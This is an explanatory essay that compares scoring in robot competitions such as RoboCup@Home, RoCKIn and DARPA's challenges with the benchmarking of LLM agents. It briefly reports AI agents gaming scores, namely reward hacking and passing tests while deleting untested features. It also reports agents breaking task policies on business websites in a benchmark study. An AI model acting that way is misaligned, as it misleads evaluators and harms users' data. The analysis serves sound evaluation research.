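# What refereed robot competitions teach about evaluating AI agents

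## What are refereed robot competitions, and why compare them with tests of AI agents?

In a refereed robot competition, teams' robots perform set tasks live, under written rules that human referees apply. The tasks range from fetching a drink in a mock apartment to driving across a desert. A referee watches each attempt, called a run, records the score, and may stop the run. Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015), in *Competitions for Benchmarking*, write that such contests have been popular since the 1970s and that organisers have always wanted them to entertain, teach and advance research, goals that often conflict. Measuring what robots can do became a goal later.

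People who test AI systems now face a similar measurement problem. An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a robot's controls. Its behaviour is open-ended, meaning it can complete or fail a task in more ways than the task's author can list beforehand. Referees at robot competitions have scored such behaviour for two decades.

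### Three families of events

RoboCup@Home tests robots for household help. It is part of RoboCup, which began in 1997 with robot soccer and later expanded to homes, workplaces and rescue (Winfield and Studley, *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, 2023). The home league started in 2006. Iocchi, Holz and colleagues, several of whom have sat on the league's committees, write in *RoboCup@Home* that its main characteristic is that the tests change every year while the basic abilities they require, such as navigation, speech and handling objects, stay the same. They wanted to make it hard for a team to get by with a separate ad hoc system for each task. The league is small. For the 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea, RoboCup@Home (2026) listed 15 teams that had confirmed their place by 7 March and others that had qualified but not yet confirmed.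 RoboCup as a whole drew 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to Tsinghua University (2026).

This series of European competitions began with RoCKIn, an EU project that tried to make competitions more like scientific experiments. Its first event, in Toulouse in November 2014, drew seven teams to a home challenge, where robots looked after a fictional old lady named Granny Annie, and three to a factory challenge. RoCKIn used two kinds of test: task benchmarks, which test a whole robot on a complete task, and functionality benchmarks, which test one ability, such as object recognition, in isolation. Winfield and Studley report that euRathlon, a contest for search-and-rescue robots on land, at sea and in the air, adopted the same scheme, as did the European Robotics League, which succeeded both competitions. According to UWE Bristol's *SciRoc* page, the league aims more to replicate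 consistent benchmark results than to name the winner of a single event.

The league still runs, although the pandemic forced it to postpone its 2020/21 season. euRobotics' *ERL2026 Event overview* records a competition in The Hague on 13–15 May 2026, with five "episodes" that included coastal inspection, emergency response and robot baristas. Teams came from France, the UK and the Netherlands, and a couple of others dropped out late. Public engagement was one of the event's stated objectives. In euRobotics' *ERL 2026 on the beach at Scheveningen*, the organisers say wind pushed drones into the pier's pillars and forced some episodes indoors, so conditions were less controlled than in RoCKIn's apartment.

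DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set one very hard goal for each of its prize competitions. For the first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set out. The best travelled about seven miles, one hit a fence, and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, according to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress.

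The agency doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, this time after a long selection process. It received 195 applications and 136 videos, and staff then visited 118 teams to watch each vehicle attempt three runs over a course of about 200 metres. Forty-three teams went on to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway, and 23 of those went on to the desert. DARPA closed the area around the route to teams from late July and revealed the route only two hours before each start. A control vehicle followed every entrant, and DARPA staff could halt the robot with a wireless emergency stop.

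Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, according to DARPA's ten-year retrospective (DARPA, 2014). The fifth finisher, a truck named TerraMax, was still about 50 miles short at sunset. Officials stopped it for the safety of the crew behind it, then let it continue because they judged that it could still make the ten-hour limit. Its listed average of 10.2 miles per hour implies a time of nearly thirteen hours, so it missed the limit. DARPA had provided for such judgment calls in an early version of the Grand Challenge rules, which gave a Chief Judge final authority on all rulings.

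Three more competitions followed. The Urban Challenge of 2007 put driverless cars in traffic. The Robotics Challenge (2013 to 2015) tested disaster-response robots that people partly controlled, and the Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021) sent robots to search tunnels and caves.

### One run, from inspection to signature

RoboCup@Home's General Purpose Service Robot test comes closest to what people now ask of an LLM agent, because the robot must carry out commands that its team has never seen. The technical committee, which writes the league's rulebook and settles disputes about it, publishes the rules well before the event. For example, Rügemer (2025) announced the current rules seven months ahead, in *RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook*. *Rules & Regulations* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure.

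Every robot has to pass an inspection in the days before the tests. It has three minutes to drive into the arena, a furnished mock apartment, stop at a set point and leave by another door. Members of the technical committee check the emergency button, the loudness of the robot's voice and any outside computers it relies on, and one of them steps in front of it to see whether it avoids a collision. The team leader also signs a safety statement. The form in RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2026) sets a speed limit near people of 6 km/h, a walking pace, and says the team must stop its robot if there is even a remote possibility of danger.

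At least two hours before the test, the organising committee generates the commands with a program that anyone can download, then has an LLM reword them. A request for a coke from the kitchen might become an instruction to go to the kitchen, find a coke and bring it back. Each command can have up to three rewordings, each simpler than the last. The committee keeps the commands and rewordings secret. Teams can use the program to learn what kind of command to expect and practise on thousands of examples, but they can't prepare for the three commands they will be given.

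When its turn comes, the robot waits outside the closed door with one team member. The referee, a member of the technical committee, stands inside with one or more assistants who keep time and help with the score sheet. The competing teams supply people for these jobs, and a team loses 250 points if its referee or assistant fails to turn up. The referee opens the door to signal the start, and the robot has seven minutes. From then on, the team may not steer the robot or coach anyone who talks to it.

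The robot drives to an agreed instruction point, where the referee, now acting as operator, speaks the commands. The robot chooses whether to hear all three at once or one at a time. If it doesn't understand, the operator may repeat the command. The robot may also ask for a simpler wording, but it loses points for this. After about three failures the team can bring in an operator it chooses, again for a points penalty, and that person may use only the prepared rewordings. The robot then shows that it has made a plan and sets off to look for the coke. Each time it returns to the instruction point, the referee pauses the clock and resets the arena for the next command.

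A run can also end early. The referee can stop it by pressing the emergency button, and the rules allow no discussion. A robot that makes no progress for 30 seconds has to leave the arena. The team may ask for one restart if the robot has not yet reached 40 points. It then forfeits the points scored so far and has 60 seconds to get the robot going again from the starting position while the clock runs.

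At the end, the referee fills in a one-page sheet, which has a box for remarks and spaces for the referee and the team leader to sign. Teams repeat the test on different days, so the sheet has a column for each of three tries. The listed achievements add up to 1,490 points, 750 of them for solving the three commands. Once both have signed, the technical committee's decision is final.

### How an agent evaluation runs

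Most tests of LLM agents have no referee. They usually use a static benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a scoring procedure that evaluators reuse unchanged for every system. A harness and a grader do the jobs that people do in the arena at a robot competition. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns the score.

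Suppose one task is to repair a small calendar program that gets leap years wrong. The harness starts a fresh virtual computer with the faulty program on it and gives the model a sentence or two of instructions. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the files, and the harness executes it and returns the output. This repeats for dozens of steps, until the model reports that it is finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. The grader, in this case a program, then runs a set of tests that were not shown to the model. The run scores one if the calendar now handles 29 February correctly and zero otherwise. The harness then deletes the virtual computer. There are several hundred tasks, and the harness probably runs many of them at the same time. The published result is the share of tasks that passed.

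Quite possibly nobody reads those runs. If the agent fixed the leap-year handling but deleted a feature that no test covers, it would still score one.

### Competition and experiment

Whether a robot competition or a test of AI agents measures anything depends on its repeatability and reproducibility, which are easily confused. A test is repeatable if the same system gets a similar result over several runs, and reproducible if other people can recreate the test and get the same result. Amigoni and colleagues take this distinction from the philosophy of science. Repeatability requires several trials, if possible at different times and places, to guard against luck, while reproducibility requires full documentation. Winfield and Studley trace the word "benchmark" to gunsmiths who fixed a rifle to a bench and compared the spread of several identical shots, though the word may instead come from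 surveying. Fixing the rifle meant that the marksman couldn't cause the differences between shots.

By that standard a competition looks like a poor experiment. Amigoni and colleagues write that an experiment tests a specific hypothesis, while a competition usually evaluates general abilities. An experimenter also wants to explain and share a result, while a competitor mostly wants a working solution. Iocchi and colleagues wrote in the same year that nobody can reproduce a competition perfectly, because nobody can recreate the same scene down to the background noise. RoboCup@Home does not even specify the shape of the apartment. Organisers usually leave repeatability aside too, and each test normally happens once because there isn't time for more.

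The 2005 Grand Challenge shows how much a single run can mislead. Of the 43 teams at the qualifying event, 23 finished the course at least once, but only five finished it on all three runs. The share of teams that could do the course therefore falls from more than half to about one in nine if the standard is every run rather than the best run. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to try the qualifying course, completed it on its first attempt but stopped 23 miles into the desert race. Even so, DARPA found that performance at the qualifying event correlated highly with performance in the race, which suggests that several runs on a short course were informative about performance on a long one.

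RoCKIn's organisers tried to make results reproducible and repeatable while keeping the contest. For reproducibility, they published the layout of the arenas, the wall materials and the objects, including the plants, and they recorded sensor data so that other researchers could rerun their own software on it. For repeatability, they offered each team three to five runs of every task. They also proposed holding each test in more than one setting, where each setting fits the written description but differs in whatever the description leaves open. If a robot succeeded in both settings, they would call the capability "stable or solved". Two settings seem to me too few for "solved", but the principle is sound and applies directly to agents, whose results can change with the wording of an instruction. The organisers admitted that they had too little data from Toulouse for a statistical analysis.

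RoboCup@Home has since moved the same way. Until 2025, only some teams advanced to the later stages, which limited how many runs each team got. The committee replaced that system in its *2026.1* rules with four tasks that every team repeats on several days, and gave more consistent evaluation as a reason in the change log. The ranking still uses only a team's best score on each task, so a robot that succeeds once and fails twice ranks the same as one that succeeds every time.

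An agent evaluation is much easier to recreate and repeat than a robot competition. Anyone with the tasks, the harness and the grader can recreate the test, at least while the same version of the model remains available. Repeating it takes only computing time. Repeated runs are still necessary because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same start can end differently.

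### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Both kinds of task take many steps. To deliver the coke, a robot has to hear the command, plan, find the kitchen, recognise the can, grasp it and find its way back, and a mistake at any step can spoil all the later ones. The same is true when an agent fixes a bug. In both cases, whoever scores the run has to deal with partial successes and unusual ways of reaching the right result.

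Competitors in both fields also work towards the score. Iocchi and colleagues observe that the choice of tasks and points affects how teams develop their robots, and they deliberately used this to push teams towards balanced systems. Scoring can also tempt teams to seek points without attempting the task, which Hart and colleagues have to forbid explicitly. AI developers likewise have an incentive to work towards the score when a benchmark result helps to sell a model. The two fields now overlap, since some RoboCup@Home teams use an LLM to turn a spoken request into calls to the robot's functions, which makes the robot an LLM agent by the definition above.

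Robot competitions and tests of AI agents differ greatly, mostly in practical ways. Robot runs take a lot of time and space to arrange. DARPA needed more than a year of preparation and a closed stretch of desert to hold one race with 23 vehicles, and RoboCup@Home has to fit all its teams into two arenas over a few days. With so few runs, it makes sense to have a trained person watch each one. An evaluator with ten thousand agent runs can't do that for all of them, but can still examine a sample closely.

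Robots can also hurt people. The 2005 Grand Challenge admitted vehicles of up to 20 tons, and much of a robot referee's job, from the inspection to the emergency button, is mainly about safety and only secondarily about measurement. An AI agent needs few of these precautions inside a sealed virtual computer, but it needs more if it has access to real email accounts or payment systems.

Finally, software is easy to copy and restart. In 2015, Iocchi and colleagues distinguished software competitions, which organisers can replicate at another time and place, from physical ones, which they can't replicate exactly at a reasonable cost. For example, organisers can't reproduce the wind at Scheveningen for a second attempt. Hardware can also fail, as in Toulouse, where robots failed to start in seven of 76 runs. When a virtual computer crashes before an agent has begun, the evaluator can discard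 the run and start an identical one within seconds.

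## How is open-ended behaviour turned into a score?

To rank robots, organisers have to reduce each run to a number or a place in an order. When a robot fetches a drink, its score records only part of what an observer could say went well or badly, and whoever writes the scoring rules chooses which part. The rules of RoboCup@Home, RoCKIn and DARPA's Subterranean Challenge differ enough that the same run could do well under one set and badly under another.

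### RoboCup@Home: points for each sub-task

In 2006 and 2007, a RoboCup@Home team got the full score for a test if its robot completed the whole task and zero otherwise, which was the usual result. In 2006, teams scored in only 17% of the 66 tests they attempted, according to Holz, Iocchi and van der Zant in *Benchmarking Intelligent Service Robots through Scientific Competitions*. A robot that found the right drink and dropped it on the way back got the same zero as one that never left the start. Iocchi and colleagues complained that in some cases they couldn't reward partial success, and that they couldn't tell from the scores which abilities were improving.

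In 2008 the organisers split each test into a sequence of phases. Each phase carries a fixed number of points, which the robot gets in full or not at all, and the test score is the sum. The robot must complete each phase before starting the next. Suppose a test has four phases worth 100 points each: understand the order, find the drink, grasp it, and deliver it. A robot that can't grasp the drink gets 200 points, even if it could have delivered it.

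The share of tests in which a team scored something rose to 59% in 2008 and 83% in 2009. Holz, Iocchi and van der Zant take this as a sign of better robots. But some of the rise probably comes from the new scoring, because a single completed phase now counted as a success.

Organisers who divide a task into phases must decide how much partial completion is worth. If the early phases carry most of the points, a team can do well with a robot that never finishes a task, and may be tempted to build one. If the last phase carries most of the points, the test is nearly all-or-nothing again. The current General Purpose Service Robot test falls between the two, with about half the points for solving the commands. Adding up points also lets a robot make up for a weak skill with a strong one. The fixed sequence of phases limits this, because a robot that lacks an early skill never reaches the later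 points. This favours the balanced robots that the organisers wanted.

### Dividing the credit between skills

The organisers also wanted to know which skills were improving across the league, even though the tests changed every year. They used a separate analysis that does not affect the ranking. For each phase of a test, they list the required skills and give each one a weight, with the weights summing to 1. In Iocchi and colleagues' example, a phase requires navigation, weighted 0.7, and person tracking, weighted 0.3. If a robot earns 100 points for completing the phase, the analysis credits 70 to navigation and 30 to person tracking. A skill's final score is the total points credited to it across all tests, divided by the most it could have received.

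When a robot fails a phase, its score doesn't show which skill was at fault. A robot that drives smoothly but follows the wrong person gets nothing for the phase, missing 70 points for navigation and 30 for person tracking, even though only the tracking failed. A robot that recognises its guide perfectly but gets stuck on a carpet gets the same scores. Iocchi and colleagues could conclude only that at least one of the required skills had failed, because they had no access to the robot's internal state. Watching the run doesn't identify the fault either, because a robot that loses its guide may have confused two people or taken a bad path that put the guide out of view.

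Phases that a robot never reaches distort the figures further. Finalists averaged only 23% on navigation in 2012. Holz, Iocchi and van der Zant attribute this to the rules, which made some navigation points available only after the robot had achieved something else. A robot that navigated well could therefore get a low navigation score because it couldn't pick up a cup.

The weights are estimates. Iocchi and colleagues admit that the right weights depend on how each robot works and so should differ between teams, but the league used a single set based on the organisers' experience. It also isn't entirely clear what a weight measures. In *On RoboCup@Home*, Holz, Ruiz del Solar and colleagues say it could be either the share that a skill contributes to success or the probability that the skill was the cause if the phase fails. One number can't be right for both readings if, for example, a robot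 needs navigation throughout a phase and hardly ever gets it wrong, while recognising a face takes a second and goes wrong half the time.

The figures were still useful for the league as a whole. Gesture recognition scored zero in 2008 and 2009 because teams hadn't built it, and offering more points didn't persuade them to. The organisers then created situations where speech was likely to fail and a gesture was the only practical way to communicate. The best team scored 62% on gestures in 2010 and 100% in 2011. The choice of weights hardly matters when every finalist scores zero for two years, but it makes a gap of a few points between two teams' navigation scores much less meaningful.

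### RoCKIn: a ranking without points

RoCKIn's organisers ranked robots on complete tasks without adding up points. They wrote three lists for each task benchmark. *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League* (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) defines these as achievements (what the robot should do), penalised behaviours (what it should not do) and disqualifying behaviours (what it must not do).

Amigoni and colleagues list the achievements and penalised behaviours for a task in which a robot looks after Granny Annie's comfort. The five achievements were coming to her room when called, understanding her commands, operating the right devices, finding the right objects and bringing them to her. The robot was penalised if it bumped into furniture, dropped an object or stopped working, and disqualified if it hit her.

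The ranking then took three steps:

1. If the robot did anything on the disqualifying list, it went into class 0, the lowest, and the scoring stopped there.
2. Otherwise, its class was the number of achievements it had reached, and a higher class always ranked above a lower one.
3. Within a class, the robot with fewer penalties ranked higher. If penalties were equal too, the faster robot won.

Suppose robot X brings Granny Annie everything she asked for, but bumps into the furniture twice and drops something, which gives it five achievements and three penalties. Robot Y finds the right objects without touching anything it shouldn't, but fails to bring them, which gives it four achievements and no penalties. On an ordinary points scale, with 10 points for an achievement and minus 5 for a penalty, Y wins by 40 to 35. Under RoCKIn's rules, X's five achievements put it in class 5 and Y's four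 put it in class 4, so X wins. It would still win if it had bumped into the furniture twenty times.

The result on the points scale depends on how large a penalty is relative to an achievement. If each penalty deducts 3 points, X wins by 41 to 40. The two tie when a penalty deducts a third of what an achievement earns. RoCKIn's organisers avoided choosing a ratio, but their rules in effect set two extreme ones. No number of penalties can outweigh an achievement, and a single disqualifying act outweighs any number of achievements. This is reasonable in that a robot that completes the task always ranks above one that completes only part of it. But a household might well prefer Y, especially if X dropped a full glass.

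Every item within a list also counts the same. A robot that drops a cushion gets the same penalty as one that stops working. Amigoni and colleagues considered weighted penalties but left them out because they would have made the ranking harder to understand and apply. Coming to Granny Annie's room counts as much as bringing her the right object. Equal weighting of achievements matters more here than on a points scale, because one extra achievement outweighs any difference in penalties. The organisers could change who wins by dividing the task differently, for example by splitting "finds the right objects" into one achievement per object.

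Class 0, the lowest, includes both robots that achieve nothing and robots that do everything right and then hit Granny Annie. That is fine for awarding a prize, but anyone thinking of buying a robot would want to know which kind it was.

The European Robotics League kept the scheme. Basiri and Lima (2020), in *ERL Consumer Rulebook Update (b)*, list eight achievements for a task in which the robot has to notice what has changed in the apartment, such as a closed door or rubbish on the floor. Damaging the test bed or hitting a person leads to disqualification. Organisers may extend the lists of penalised and disqualifying behaviours if necessary. This is a sensible response to open-ended behaviour, but if organisers extend a list after seeing a run, teams that ran earlier and later have competed under different rules.

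A list of achievements doesn't remove the need for judgment either. In another of the league's tasks, the robot should guide a visiting doctor to the bedroom, wait until he comes out and follow him back to the front door. The list covers all this with a single entry, that the robot shows the expected behaviour. If the robot does everything properly but waits in the doctor's way, the referee still has to choose yes or no.

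### Testing one ability at a time

RoCKIn's functionality benchmarks measure individual abilities that RoboCup@Home could only estimate through weights. Lima and colleagues give grasping as an example. If a robot has to drive to an object, recognise it and pick it up, a failed grasp may only mean that the robot stopped in the wrong place. So the tester puts the robot in a known position and gives it precise information about the object, which makes the result depend almost entirely on the grasping.

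An isolated test can reveal much more than a complete task, as the 2014 results from Toulouse show. In the speech test, robots had to extract the action ("put") and its arguments ("jar", "table") from spoken commands. The best team, from the University of Extremadura, got 76% of the actions right in its first run but only 28% of the arguments. Its robot often identified the action but not the object or the destination. In a complete task, this would have shown up only as a failed delivery. The ranking still involved a value judgment, because the organisers ranked teams by actions first and used arguments only to break ties, even though a robot that fetches the wrong object is of little use to its owner.

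The object recognition test was quite coarse. Each team had up to four attempts to identify ten objects on a table, and its best attempt counted. The top three teams got the type right for 90%, 80% and 70% of the objects, so one object separated each team from the next.

Lima and colleagues wanted to test a robot's modules both in isolation and in complete tasks, because a module may do well alone and badly in the complete system. They point out that only a task benchmark shows how well a team has integrated its modules.

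With both sets of scores they also hoped to calculate how much each ability contributes to a task. For this they borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are abilities and the gain is the task score. Imagine adding the abilities to a robot one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the task score rises when the ability you care about is added. Do this for every possible order. The average rise is that ability's Shapley value:

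φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(abilities before i, together with i) − v(abilities before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n abilities, and v is the task score that a given set of abilities achieves.

Suppose a robot that has to follow a person scores 20 with navigation alone, 0 with person tracking alone and 100 with both. If navigation is added first, it contributes 20 and tracking contributes 80. If tracking is added first, it contributes 0 and navigation contributes 100. Averaged over the two orders, navigation contributes 60 and tracking 40, which sum to the full 100.

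Unlike RoboCup@Home's weights, these numbers would come from measurements, but the measurements are hard to get. RoboCup@Home tracks nine abilities, which makes 512 possible combinations, and the formula needs a task score for each. Most of those combinations wouldn't make a useful robot, because a household robot without navigation can't begin most tasks. After Toulouse, Amigoni and colleagues still said they planned to investigate the Shapley analysis. It would be easier with an LLM agent, since an evaluator can switch off its browser or its memory and run every task again.

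### The Subterranean Challenge: counting correct reports

DARPA scored its Subterranean Challenge much more simply, by how many hidden objects a team could find. For the final, in September 2021, eight teams sent robots into a course of tunnels, a mock subway and caves in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. DARPA had hidden 40 objects of ten types, including mobile phones, ropes, a room filled with gas and heated mannequins that stood for survivors. Each team had an hour, and only one person per team could communicate with the robots.

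DARPA kept the positions of the objects secret, but the course was not completely new to the teams by the final. Kottege, Williams and colleagues, who competed as CSIRO Data61, had lost a robot on the same train tracks in both preliminary runs (*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, 2023). In the final, their supervisor steered the next robot away from the tracks.

Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), a team scored by sending an object's type and coordinates to DARPA's computer. A report earned one point, but only if the type was correct and the position was within five metres of the true one. The team learned the result within about a second and could correct a wrong report, but each attempt used one of its 45 allowed reports.

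DARPA set this cap to discourage guessing. A team that hoped to find all 40 objects could make only five mistakes. The first preliminary run by Kottege and colleagues suggests how many false reports a team might have submitted without the cap. In that half-hour run, their robots tried to send the supervisor 188 camera detections, of which 175 were false. In about a quarter of the false ones, a robot had mistaken part of itself for an object. The team had only 25 reports for the run, so the supervisor had to sift through the detections first, which took attention away from the robots. In the final, the team never reported three gas and phone signals that its robots had picked up, partly because the supervisor was too busy to work out where they came from.

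The cap on reports is fairly lenient for a team that doesn't find much. A team that ended with 23 points could have made 22 false reports without lowering its score. DARPA could instead have deducted points for each false report. Choosing a cap was another hidden value judgment, and a debatable one for a contest about rescue, where a false report could needlessly send people into a collapsing tunnel.

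CSIRO Data61 and CERBERUS both finished with 23 points, and the next best teams had 18 and 17, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). DARPA's first tie-break favoured the team whose last successful report came earlier. CERBERUS made its last one with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS won $2 million and CSIRO Data61 $1 million. DARPA notes that CSIRO Data61, which ran a few hours later, didn't know what score it had to beat. Kottege and colleagues write that CSIRO Data61 was one minute, one centimetre or one extra report away from first place. The result was fair under the published rules, but it is almost no evidence that one team's robots were better.

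The tie-break is also an odd measure of speed. Time did not count towards the score itself. A team that found 22 objects in the first ten minutes and its 23rd in the last ten seconds would have lost to a team that found nothing for fifty minutes and then 23 objects in five. DARPA would have compared the times of the first reports only if the times of the last reports had been equal.

Every object counted equally, so a survivor was worth the same as a rope, even though DARPA had designed the challenge around rescue, where finding a survivor matters far more. The five-metre limit was also abrupt, since a report 4.9 metres out scored and one 5.1 metres out did not. Kottege and colleagues cite a later analysis that changed this limit and also compared the teams on other measures, such as the accuracy and coverage of their maps.

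In return, DARPA got a score that hardly depended on anyone's opinion of how the robots behaved. Teams could use legs, tracks or propellers, and nobody had to foresee what a robot might do in a cave. By the end of CSIRO Data61's run, two of its four ground robots had fallen over and a third had come off its tracks. Under RoCKIn's rules, a referee might well have recorded three penalties. Under DARPA's, the team lost only the points for whatever those robots would have found next.

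### How tests of LLM agents are scored

Many agent evaluations give one point or none, as RoboCup@Home did in 2006. One example is Terminal-Bench, which Merrill, Shaw and colleagues described in 2026. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. As in the earlier example of the calendar program, the agent passes a task only if the final state of its virtual computer satisfies every test. Like DARPA, the designers judge the outcome and leave the method to the competitor. All-or-nothing scoring does less harm here than it did in the robot league, because we can learn more about a system from 89 results than from a handful. But an agent that almost finishes a task still gets nothing for it. The designers also imply that anything their tests don't cover doesn't matter.

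TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues released in December 2024 and updated in 2025, gives partial credit. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a set number of points. An agent that completes the whole task scores 100%. Otherwise, its score is half the share of points it earned. An agent with four points out of five scores 40%, and the fifth point would add the other 60 percentage points. As with RoCKIn's classes, a complete run of a task always beats an incomplete one. This is not true of the average over many tasks, where an agent that nearly finishes every task can outscore one that completes a third of them and earns no points on the rest.

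A rubric is a more detailed list of criteria, usually with weights. PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, written with help from the papers' authors and arranged as a tree for each paper. A grader, normally another model, marks each of the smallest criteria as met or not met. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, up to a single score for the whole paper. Unlike a robot in RoboCup@Home, an agent can fail an early criterion and still earn credit for later ones. The weights are the rubric writers' estimates of how important each part is. RoboCup@Home's skill weights are also expert estimates, but PaperBench's weights determine the result. If the writers had thought running the experiments mattered more than writing the code, the same work could have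 received quite a different score.

### Can an agent be disqualified?

None of these three benchmarks has a general list of things that an agent must not do to people or their property. A Terminal-Bench task can include a test that checks whether the agent touched a certain file, and an agent that did so fails the whole task. But such a test catches only damage that the task writer anticipated, and each task needs its own. In TheAgentCompany, an agent loses points for damage only if the damage affects a checkpoint.

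PaperBench does disqualify any attempt that uses the original code of the paper being replicated. That rule is meant to protect the measurement from cheating, whereas RoCKIn's disqualifications were meant to protect Granny Annie.

A closer equivalent is ST-WebAgentBench, by Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, first released in 2024 and later expanded. It tests agents that use business websites and attaches policies to each task, such as asking the user before deleting a record. The main measure, "completion under policy", counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any policies. For the three agents tested, this rate was on average less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate, so more than a third of ordinary completions involved a violation. Reporting both rates also lets readers distinguish an agent that breaks the rules from one that gets nothing done, a distinction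 that RoCKIn's class 0 does not make.

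## How do competitors exploit the rules, and how do organisers respond?

A score measures only part of what a robot did, so a team can sometimes raise it without getting closer to finishing the job. Roboticists call this point-chasing, and machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking. The general term, rule exploitation, means gaining score without doing what the organisers meant the task to require. To an observer, it can look a lot like good judgment, because a sensible team also skips what its robot can't do and collects points elsewhere.

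### Easy objects in 2017

In *Summarizing achievements in over eleven years of competition*, Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) reviewed RoboCup@Home, where they had competed and refereed since 2007. Among other things, they wanted to know whether a score reflected an actual attempt at the task or "just point-chasing". They relied on rulebooks, videos, teams' papers and their own experience, because the tests and points had changed too often to compare scores directly across years.

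Scores for handling objects were very low. In 2017 the best team earned 6.0% of the available points for storing groceries, and the fifth-best earned 2.0%. For setting and clearing a table, the top two teams earned 5.1% each and the next three 2.6%. Almost no team tried to move any groceries. At the table, every team chose objects that were easy to grasp and skipped the cutlery and the pouring.

Robots had already done harder tasks in open demonstrations, where a team chooses what to show. They had helped a person carry a table, watered plants and moved a tray with two hands. The organisers then put many of these tasks into the standard tests, but few teams attempted them. Referees believed that a demonstration lets a team make last-minute adjustments that often decide whether the robot succeeds.

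Most of this looks like teams choosing what their robots can do in the time allowed. A team whose gripper fumbles forks is right to move the cup instead, and the robot's owner then has one thing fewer to carry. A useful test is whether the way the robot earned its points helped the person who wanted the job done. The grocery results are more doubtful by that test, since robots that moved nothing still scored. But a team that was good at exploiting the rules would have scored more than 6%. More probably, the test was too hard for most robots and teams had spent their months of preparation on something else.

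Skipping hard tasks weakens the measurement even when teams do it honestly. If every team avoids the cutlery, nobody learns which robot handles a fork best. Matamoros and colleagues found the same pattern in the tests with spoken commands, where teams could choose among categories of command and none chose those that required the most reasoning about the surroundings.

In the 2026 rules, Hart and colleagues tell teams that a robot should skip or postpone whatever it can't do, and carry on with the rest, before it asks a person for help. The rules also award fewer points for easier choices. In the kitchen test, a robot may take two familiar objects from a side table instead of two harder ones from the dining table. Picking up and placing a dining-table object earns 90 points in total, while a side-table object earns 50. Because the scoring already accounts for the difference, the referee doesn't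 have to decide whether the easier choice was fair.

### The fair-play rule

The same rulebook has a general rule on fair play. It forbids pretending that a robot is acting autonomously when it isn't, deliberately making other robots fail, and "exploiting the rules", which it defines as trying to score without attempting to solve the task. A team that breaks the rule is disqualified from the test in progress and loses 500 points, and the technical committee may exclude it from the whole competition. A team that misses its slot without warning also loses 500 points, so the fixed part of the punishment is fairly mild.

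The clause covers exploits that nobody has thought of yet, which no list of specific prohibitions can do. Its weakness is that it depends on the team's intent. A robot might drive to the table, show on its screen that it has recognised five objects, and never move its arm. The team may have decided months ago that grasping wasn't worth the trouble, or the robot may have looked for a safe grasp and failed to find one. The referee sees the same run and records the same points in both cases.

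So the referee has to judge using evidence from outside the run. They could ask whether the robot grasped anything on an earlier day, or have the team leader explain what the arm was supposed to do. The answers may still leave doubt, and an honest team with a weak robot would lose 500 points if the verdict were wrong. A referee who worries about this will probably use the clause only in blatant cases.

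More specific rules also need judgment, but usually about something referees can see. In the kitchen test, the robot can earn points for pouring milk and cereal into a bowl. Hart and colleagues specify that a couple of drops of milk or bits of cereal is not enough, and they require "a significant amount" without saying how much. Two referees looking at the same half-filled bowl might disagree about whether it qualifies.

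### Repairs to the score sheet

The league relies much more on adjusting its tests and points so that an honest attempt scores higher than a workaround. In an early example, teams gave their operators wireless or headset microphones because competition halls are noisy. This made the speech easier to recognise but removed much of the difficulty of talking to a robot across a room. The organisers banned these microphones, and teams switched to directional ones.

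After poor results in 2017, the RoboCup@Home (2018) rulebook awarded points for each grocery item the robot moved. It also replaced the table test with one in which the robot clears a table and loads a dishwasher. In the extended command test, each robot now received a normal, an incomplete and an erroneous command at random, which made it harder for a team to stick to the kind it preferred.

RoboCup@Home added small rewards for attempting tasks to its 2024 rules to encourage teams, according to the league's *Recent Releases of rulebook*. The league also tries out its rules at a smaller event, the German Open. *Updated Rulebook 2024 Release* (Kummert, 2024) announced changes to points and penalties in May 2024, based on feedback from the German Open and in time for that year's main competition in Eindhoven.

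The league discusses its rules in an open online repository, so the reasoning behind one rule change is public. After the 2025 German Open, LeroyR (2025), in *[GO Feedback] Score for manipulation items feel too low*, complained that a robot that picked up and placed one object finished only 100 points ahead of a robot that handled nothing, and could even finish behind it. In LeroyR's example, one robot drives to the right place and draws boxes around five objects on its screen, for 90 points. A second robot, the only one that tries to do the job, drives there, picks up an object it has misidentified and puts it in the wrong location, for 80 points.

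Another contributor replied that, in theory, no team could score without performing part of the main goal. Either referees weren't applying that condition, or drawing boxes satisfied it.

The proposed change added two bonuses of 50 points, one for picking and one for placing, which each robot could earn only once. With both, the second robot would have had 180 points. LeroyR rejected the more obvious fix of raising the points for every object handled, because the tests repeat the same action many times and a general increase would have given them too much weight in the competition. The change also penalised wrong boxes, so that a robot couldn't gain points by labelling everything in sight. DARPA's cap on reports in the Subterranean Challenge served much the same purpose.

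The 2026 kitchen test still has a one-time bonus, which gives an extra 100 points for the first successful pick. A robot that handles nothing can score at most 195 points, by reaching the table, recognising all twelve objects and indicating where two of them belong on a shelf. A robot that recognises a single object on the dining table, picks it up and puts it in the right place gets 215. Without the bonus it would get 115, well below what a robot could score without handling anything.

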